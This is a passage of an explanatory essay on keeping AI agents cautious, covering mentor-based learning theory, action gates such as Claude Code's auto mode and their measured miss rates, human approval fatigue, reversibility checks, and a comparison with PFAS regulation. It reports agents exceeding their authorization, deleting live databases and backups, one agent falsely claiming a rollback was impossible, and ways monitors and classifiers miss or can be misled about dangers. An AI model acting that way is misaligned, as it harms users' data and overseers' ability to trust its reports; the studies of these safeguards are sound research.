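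Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts. With α near 0, the check blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few pulls and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the theories. In this game, the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024, where the check is overcautious.

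The true theory also has to be among those the agent considers. Before 1974, nobody on a committee about CFCs would have had a theory in which CFCs destroyed ozone. Cohen and Hutter can avoid this problem by including every computable theory, but that makes the calculation intractable.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent similarly cautious by changing what it believes it could lose. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a large negative reward, −*L*, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent loss is enough to bring in the mentor, because the expected value is then at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002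 = −1.

The agent expects such a loss because it assigns some probability to every computable world, and more to those with shorter descriptions. One of these worlds matches everything the agent has seen so far but has an extra rule, such as "after the first deletion of an encryption key, every reward is −*L*". If nobody has ever deleted a key, nothing in the agent's experience counts against that rule. The same is true of any other event that has never happened, including one the designers never thought of.

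The protection is strongest for events that are simple to describe. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event. If *L* is at least 2^(*K*+*C*), where *C* is a constant, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in *K* doubles the required *L*, so guarding against a disaster that takes a long program to recognize may require an impractically large *L*.

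Mentors also take control at random so that the agent can learn from them. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyze, the chance of starting such a period is *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, and the periods slowly lengthen. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, around the millionth step it has a 1 percent chance of starting a period of about 230 steps, so the mentor is in charge about 70 percent of the time. Around the billionth step, the share is still about 26 percent. It tends to zero, but a company would have to pay for a lot of supervision before it became small.

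The agent can't be computed exactly, and nobody knows yet how well an approximation would work on real tasks. It avoids good novelties along with bad ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Impact penalties have a similar problem with helpers that an agent might build.

### Holding back without a mentor

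Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask for help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) give the agent a policy that works in familiar situations and let it choose at each step whether to follow it or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, although the reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms act on the first step because they begin by trying every option once. Even a cautious agent has no safe way to learn where acting would help if all the situations are far from familiar ones, so its best choice is to abstain every time.

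The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar region and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. It accepts some bad outcomes in the familiar region because they are tolerable. Outside the boundary it learns nothing, since abstaining does not reveal what acting would have done. For example, an agent that never touches encrypted volumes does not learn what touching them would do, however long it runs.

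The bound on regret grows roughly as *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)), which is 10,000 after a million steps in one dimension. But the full formula multiplies this by (ln *T*)^(*n*+1), or about 190 here. With the other constants set to 1, the bound is 1.9 million, while always abstaining would give a regret of at most a million. The bound falls below this maximum regret from always abstaining only after about 25 million steps. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for short runs.

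### When the mentor doesn't know either

The guarantees for agents with mentors depend on how reliably the mentors avoid catastrophe. If a mentor has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps is only 37 percent, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

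What the agent asks also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one that the mentor would never take. "What would you do with this volume?" is therefore a safer question than "May I delete this volume?", because the second requires the mentor to spot the danger in the agent's plan.

When nobody has characterized a harm, both questions may be unhelpful. Asking works well when a colleague knows what is on a storage volume. If the volume's owner left years ago, the mentor may only be able to guess. An agent built to reuse answers will apply that guess to every similar volume, so one mistaken approval could lead to hundreds of deletions.

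Regulators in this position order tests, as the EPA did for the carbon nanotube. A mentor could likewise tell the agent to detach the volume for a week and notify all staff, if the information is worth the trouble. The theory allows this because the mentor can name any available action, including a test. But if a form has only "approve" and "deny" buttons, a mentor who doesn't know the answer has to pick one, and the agent then learns from that choice as if the mentor had known. Even a mentor who does know may answer carelessly when there are too many requests.

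### When the unfamiliar looks familiar

The asking algorithm has to measure perfectly how similar a new situation is to old ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. If an agent compares storage volumes only by size, age and date of last use, a volume that holds the backup keys may look just like a hundred harmless ones.

CFCs would have passed a similar comparison, because the usual measures left out effects on the stratosphere. Designers can add more measures, but each one makes close precedents harder to find. Going from five measures to ten raises the bound on the number of questions an agent asks in a million steps from 316,000 to 534,000.

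The agent may also misjudge how safe its past actions were. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as every harm is recorded. An agent that learns from complaints may therefore treat a kind of deletion as familiar and safe when nobody has yet noticed that the files are gone.

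### When doing nothing is costly

Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain safely because the model fixes the reward for abstaining at zero. But doing nothing can cause a loss in the cases of the hospital's power supply and the full disk. In the earlier example with a benefit of 100 and a possible loss of 100,000, a loss of 900 from doing nothing would raise the probability of harm below which the agent should act from 0.001 to 0.01. An agent that still assumed inaction caused no loss would wrongly hold back at a probability of 0.005.

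Asking takes time too, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits for a reply. In the case of the full disk, it might move recently created temporary files to spare storage, which is easy to reverse.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. When Claude works autonomously, Anthropic asks it to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further in that setting. A pause for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as sending a person a question and carrying on in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible.

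OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty.

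It is hard to call a harm foreseeable if nobody has looked for it, so a duty to be honest about uncertainty may do more to prevent such a harm than a duty to avoid foreseeable ones. If an agent is about to delete a storage volume and tells the user it doesn't know what the volume contains, the user has a reason to stop the deletion, even if neither of them can name the danger.

This guidance leaves the model to judge how unfamiliar or risky an action must be before it asks. Examples could show where to draw the line, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the old version of the spec solid and the new one similar overall.

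OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. The statement does not quantify the shortfall. The office-task study described earlier provides a partial measure, although it did not test compliance with either company's document. The models it tested, including one from each company, overstepped most often when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, which is when asking would have helped most.

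## Checking an agent's actions before they run

Written guidance helps only if the model detects that it should stop. With an action gate, separate software or a person decides whether each proposed action runs, so the gate doesn't depend on the model detecting this.

Coding agents, which write and run software, take many actions that a gate should catch, even when nobody is attacking them. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of agent software and model on harmless requests, 500 times each. In 19.5 percent of the 10,000 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorized, which researchers call "overeager" behavior. For example, agents asked only to migrate a database copied its live password into a file. The study steered its runs toward scenarios that had already triggered such behavior, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Rates for individual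 combinations ranged from 4.8 to 57.2 percent. The software around the model explained 56 percent of this variation, and the model only 21 percent.

### From proposal to outcome

A gate typically handles an action in five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action by naming a tool and its inputs, such as a command to delete one storage volume.
2. Ordinary code compares the proposal with fixed rules. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, put the rules that forbid actions first, so that they override the rules that allow them.
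3. A person or a classifier judges whatever the rules leave open. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into those that may run and those that may not.
4. The action runs, or the agent receives a refusal, preferably with a reason.
5. After a refusal, the agent tries something else, asks the user or stops.

The fifth step largely determines how much a false alarm disrupts the agent's work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate model can review requests to go beyond the agent's sandbox. After a denial, OpenAI instructs the agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user, and repeated denials end the run. In internal use, OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

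*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate called JevAct, which sends a proposed change back at most twice and then lets the next proposal through, so that a mistaken check can't block the agent forever. Codex instead falls back on refusal when a disagreement persists.

### Who has to convince whom

Gates also differ in who bears the burden of proof. There are three basic designs, though real systems often combine them.

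| Design | Burden of proof | An action of unknown effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list, enforced by ordinary code | Whoever wants an action has to get it onto the list first | Does not run unless the list covers it |
| Classifier that blocks apparent dangers | The classifier has to find a reason to block | Usually runs, unless it resembles a known danger |
| Human approval of each step | The agent has to get a person's consent | Waits for a person, who may know no more than the agent |

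*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a strict version of the closed list, which applies the fail-safe default from computer security to agents. The model chooses from a finite set of action types and fills in the details. A program that contains no language model then checks the user's identity, the session and the policy, and allows or denies the action. If that program is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can make a denied action run.

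The guarantee covers authorization, not safety in general. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. A closed list therefore stops unfamiliar actions, but not unfamiliar effects of familiar actions. For example, an agent that the list allows to edit log files could change the date format in a file read by a forgotten yearly payroll job.

### Claude Code's auto mode

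In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

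Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Check before running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching, plus specific actions the user has always allowed | Fixed rules only |
| 2 | Changes to files inside the project folder | None by the classifier, since users can review these changes through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside services | The classifier |

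Auto mode disables any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons through the case only if the first flags the action. The instructions contain more than 20 block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

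The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already consented. Leaving out tool output also keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at judging overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too and left only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangers but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

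Under this design, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Auto mode treats an action of unknown effect differently depending on what is unknown. By default, it denies actions with an unfamiliar destination. Anthropic says the classifier treats only the working folder and the project's own repositories as trusted until the user lists others. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. If a user asks for more disk space and the agent proposes to delete an unrecorded volume, the classifier would probably block the deletion, because it is irreversible and the user never mentioned that volume. The change of date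 format would probably go ahead, because it destroys nothing, leaks nothing and matches no block rule.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the process ends instead.

### Error rates in March 2026

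Anthropic published the first measurements in March 2026. They come from ordinary calls by its own employees, real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent is only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample can't include a danger that nobody noticed.

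In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorized it, a mistake that a longer list of hazards would not fix. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily authorize overwriting its history.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how often dangerous actions occur. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 calls, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile only if that action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. A false block usually means one retry, so the second stage is worthwhile if the action loses a test file, but perhaps not if it leaks a password.

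At the same rate of false blocks, an agent that makes 5,000 calls in one session would get about 20, enough to bring back manual approval even if it had done nothing wrong. But if false blocks were independent, the chance that any three given calls in a row would all be wrongly blocked is about one in 16 million. Three refusals in a row therefore suggest a persistent problem, either with what the agent is attempting or with a rule that doesn't suit the task.

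Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on running without checks, but arguably a step back from careful approval of every action.

### How carefully people check

Few people seem to check an agent's actions carefully before approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A high rate is unsurprising because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. But the same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

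To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

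The testers added little to the classifier. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so the two together would still have missed 110.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The danger was also obvious to anyone who read the prompt.

Other research also suggests that approval fatigue is a problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and their inline comments fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through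 familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Some approval prompts also leave out information that a careful user would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, approving a routine request to run a setup script can authorize whatever the script contains.

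People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the others to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked 53.9 percent of them.

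Several differences could explain why these participants blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, they had at most 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants who looked for it soon found it. Overreach was also not always harmful. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did.

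If users have limited attention, asking for their approval more often can make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that prompts the user five times with one that prompts hundreds of times. The second nominally provides more oversight, but by the 300th prompt its user may approve a malicious action out of habit. A gate should therefore prompt the user only when the answer could change the outcome.

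### Flagged sessions and unclear permission

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

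*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, reports the least favorable result. It used 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the unauthorized actions that followed. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the authorized ones.

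Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* also reports that auto mode missed 94.4 percent of overreach in the requests with the narrowest reach, compared with 77.6 percent in those with the widest. Penalties on large effects also work poorly against small harmful acts.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Together, the tests suggest that auto mode does worse when a danger is harder to recognize, although they used different versions of auto mode.

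| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with testers | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Actions that followed ambiguous requests | 81% |

### Writing the policy down

Spelling out where each rule stops can help a classifier with ambiguous cases. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this with "decision models", which answer fixed questions with probabilities and write no text. Each model judged whether proposed actions broke rules such as "permanently deletes data". The models first had only a one-sentence definition of each rule, then also received examples of actions that did and did not break it.

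| Jev 1.14, one of the models | Definitions only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations caught | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Few changes reduce both kinds of error. The interruptions had been frequent because 23 rules applied to every action. If each rule wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of harmless actions and the errors were independent, 44 percent of harmless actions would set off at least one rule. The actual figure was lower because several rules often misfired on the same action.

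All 23 models in the main comparison caught more violations when given examples. The strongest models kept their gains when more general descriptions replaced the names of commands, so they were not just matching words. On 16 new scenarios, Jev still improved from 84.6 to 95.6 percent, but those scenarios tested the same rules and did not include new kinds of danger. AI models wrote and labeled all the test cases, and Beno's company sells a gate that uses such rules.

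*Think Before You Act* measured whether agents finish their tasks correctly when a gate enforces a written policy. The system tested, JevAct, turns the policy into yes-or-no questions and into code that checks records. In simulated telephone support, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. Results for airline bookings were mixed. Much of the gain in telephone support may have come from a separate check that stopped agents from giving up too early, so the gain is a poor measure of how much harm the gate prevented.

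Policies that users write for themselves may help less. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about.

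### Blocking what is hard to undo

Another kind of gate checks whether an action is reversible, which can be easier to judge than whether it is harmful. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo. Full restoration is possible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo a leak.

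Their gate puts any unrecognized call in the least reversible class and refers it to a person, much as cautious agents in learning theory ask a mentor.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained planted attacks. They could identify the harmful action in 29 attacks, and the gate would have paused for approval in all 29. A simpler rule, which pauses before any change, would have paused in 18. The gate would have paused in the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks once the agent has read data. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But a replay can't show how people would have answered, and the studies of approval fatigue suggest that many would have clicked "yes".

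People may also disagree about what is reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with the draft classification for 75 and put 67 in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

Some gates refuse irreversible actions instead of asking about them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo each proposed call. The software scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero, and it refuses calls that score below 0.8. With this check, agents' task scores in simulated customer service rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of six models improved on airline bookings, but five of six got worse in retail, and stronger models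 often lost the most. A ban on irreversible steps can block useful work, as in the omelette example, but task scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

Blocking an action only until there is evidence for it may work better. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One gate blocked deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate cut this damage by about 72 percent, even though many agents still confessed to mistakes they had not made.

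### Testing actions with hidden effects

Nearly all these tests use dangers that people already recognize, such as deleted data, leaked passwords and unauthorized purchases. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing unknown effects. It points out that the same command can do different things in different projects. A command to clear temporary build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does. A gate that checks only the command can't distinguish between these cases.

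The Caper gate first runs an agent's command in a sealed copy of the system without network access. A model then compares a summary of the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

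| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, from the conversation alone | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test, so its figure may not match Anthropic's product. The last three rows are more informative because they differ only in the evidence the model received. Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observing a trial run, but they left the model too unsure to clear the harmless twins. Observing a trial run let it tell the harmful actions from their harmless twins. Chemical regulators face a similar choice between predicting a substance's hazards from its structure and testing it.

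Observation also took fairly little time and money. On another set of tasks, Caper typically decided in about three seconds, and the approving model cost about two cents per task. But Wu and colleagues note that a trial run covers only effects that stay inside the sealed copy, and that a tool may behave differently the next time it runs.

Other studies examine how these checks perform in unfamiliar settings. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that safety classifiers that do well on existing risks may fail when a new use brings new kinds of action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard called DeAction caught 21 percent of unsafe actions on a new test of agents that operate a computer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from written instructions, caught 48 percent. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) presents a system that writes new checks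 when it encounters an unfamiliar field, such as finance or home devices. The system scored between 0.86 and 0.92 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

The settings in these studies were new to the gates, but the researchers had to recognize every danger to score the answers. A stricter test would remove one whole kind of harm from a gate's rules, examples and training, then count how often the gate still stopped it. Even that test would cover only harms somebody had already identified.

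Caper's approver has the same limit. It can recognize that deleting source code is bad once the trial run shows the deletion. But if the agent changes the date format in the log file, the trial run shows only one altered line, and the approver, whether a model or a person, has no grounds to block the change until the payroll job fails.

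## What happens after permission is given

When a harm gets past every check before approval, as the changed date format did, limiting the damage requires somebody to notice it and tell whoever gave permission while it can still be stopped or undone. Chemical law gives companies duties that help with noticing and reporting harms, but whether anyone can undo the damage depends mostly on the substance.

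### When an old chemical has a new use

The EPA reviews a chemical for certain uses, so a different use can make the approval out of date. Under a significant new use rule, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts any use the rule covers, and the agency then reviews the plan much as it reviews a new chemical. To decide which uses to cover, the EPA considers the expected volume and how much a use would change the type, amount or duration of exposure. For example, a chemical reviewed for factory coatings might need another review before a company sells it in spray cans, because people could inhale it at home.

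In *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (March 2024), the Fifth Circuit held that a 40-year-old process was not a "new use" under an EPA rule. Inhance has treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983 so that fuel and pesticides don't seep out, and the process forms PFOA and other PFAS. In 2020 the EPA issued a significant new use rule for a group of PFAS that included these, and in December 2023 it relied on that rule to issue orders forbidding Inhance to produce them. The EPA argued that the use counted as new because the agency hadn't known about it when it wrote the rule. The court disagreed and cancelled the orders.

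The court left the EPA free to use its powers over existing chemicals, which require it to prove an unreasonable risk. Pillsbury's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* reports that in September 2024 the EPA asked for public comment on the PFAS that form in this way, as a step toward a possible rule under those powers. The court's reading of "new" is natural, but it means that a practice can gain legal protection if nobody notices it for long enough.

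### Reporting a risk and acting on it

New evidence can also make an approval out of date, even if the use stays the same. TSCA requires companies to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information pointing to a substantial risk, and the agency generally interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. REACH requires companies to update their registrations when they learn of new risks.

These duties fail if a company keeps quiet. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS to enlarged livers in rats, and the company later found evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer, but public research took decades to catch up. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA complaints that it had withheld information on PFOA, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical can pass from a pregnant woman to her fetus.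 Even an honest company is usually required only to report the evidence it has, not to look for more.

Once European authorities know of a serious risk, REACH gives them two main ways to act. One is a restriction, which bans a substance or limits its uses. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains that one ECHA committee assesses the hazards, emissions and risks, and another assesses alternatives, costs and transition periods. The European Commission then drafts the restriction, and member state representatives vote on it.

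Authorization puts the burden of proof on the user instead. After a cut-off date, no company may use a listed substance of very high concern without permission. An applicant generally has to show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Each permission covers a particular use and comes up for review after a set time.

### Why persistence matters

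Stopping a harmful use helps most if the exposure ends soon afterwards, which it does not with PFAS. According to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*, these chemicals contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, and do not degrade easily in the environment. Once they have spread through rivers, soil and people's blood, nobody can recall them the way a company recalls a product from shops.

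Suppose a factory releases one tonne of a substance every year for 30 years, then stops when somebody discovers that it is harmful. If half of the substance breaks down every *h* years, the amount in the environment after *T* years of releases is (*h*/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) tonnes.

| Time for half to break down | In the environment when releases stop | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.12 tonnes | Almost nothing |
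| 1 year | 1.4 tonnes | 0.001 tonnes |
| 10 years | 12.6 tonnes | 6.3 tonnes |
| 100 years | 27.1 tonnes | 25.3 tonnes |

The discovery comes equally late in every row. It ends exposure to the first substance within months, but 93 percent of the stock of the last one remains ten years later, and each further year of delay would have added almost a full tonne. The figures are illustrative, since PFAS differ and nobody has measured how long many of them last. But they show why a regulator might restrict a persistent substance before anyone has identified a harm.

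### Two slow responses to PFAS

Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS as a class in January 2023, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026). ECHA's risk committee backed it in March 2026. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on November 19, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that the committee also supports a restriction and that legislation should follow in early 2027.

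The proposal still has gaps. In slides from June, ECHA (2026) listed eight sectors that its committees had considered but not evaluated in detail, including military uses, explosives and some medical uses. Enforcement is also uneven, as a third of member states do not check whether companies comply with existing restrictions on PFAS, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS ("forever chemicals")* (2026). The court counts about 10,000 PFAS, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them.

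Regulators can act on smaller groups of chemicals separately. *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026), from the French campaign group Générations Futures, reported on December 4 that the EU had added one family of long-chain PFAS to its list of persistent organic pollutants.

The United States is still trying to find out what companies have made. In December 2019 Congress told the EPA to collect data from everyone who had manufactured or imported PFAS since 2011. The EPA's 2023 rule asks for uses, volumes, health effects, worker exposure and disposal, at an expected cost to companies of nearly a billion dollars, according to Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*

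Reporting was due to begin in November 2024. The EPA has postponed it three times, citing delays with its software and the need to consider comments on changes to the rule. The EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) sets the latest start at January 31, 2027, more than seven years after Congress acted. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a bill to bring the date forward (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). On December 3, the consultancy Sagentia Regulatory (2026) still expected reporting to begin in early 2027.

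The EPA is also considering exemptions for imported articles, impurities and byproducts, among others, according to Clifford Chance's *EPA further delays TSCA PFAS reporting rule* (2026). The byproduct exemption could leave out PFAS that nobody makes on purpose, such as those that entered the Cape Fear River for decades. Late data can still help people find contaminated places and stop further releases, but it doesn't remove the PFAS already there.

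### Recovery after an agent's mistake

For an agent's action, the counterpart of persistence is poor recoverability. A deletion resembles a release of PFAS if nobody can restore the data by the time they discover that they need it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three incidents in which the data survived:

- **Replit, July 2025:** An agent deleted an application's live database during a declared code freeze and told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's own rollback restored it.
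- **DataTalks.Club, February 2026:** An agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots, and the data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.
- **PocketOS, April 2026:** An agent deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups, and the hosting provider recovered the data from separate backups of its own.

In each case, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data came back through a layer that the agent could not reach.

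Kaya and colleagues then tested what determines the damage when an agent makes a mistake in a database. They built a synthetic shop with customers, orders and payments, and marked one row in every 50 as protected. In the first part, scripts carried out 22 typical mistakes on four database engines, the programs that store and retrieve the data, with no AI model involved. In the second, small language models worked on nine engines in 9,468 trials. Some tasks were harmless, but others contained a trap, such as a warning that the disk was 95 percent full with an instruction to free space immediately.

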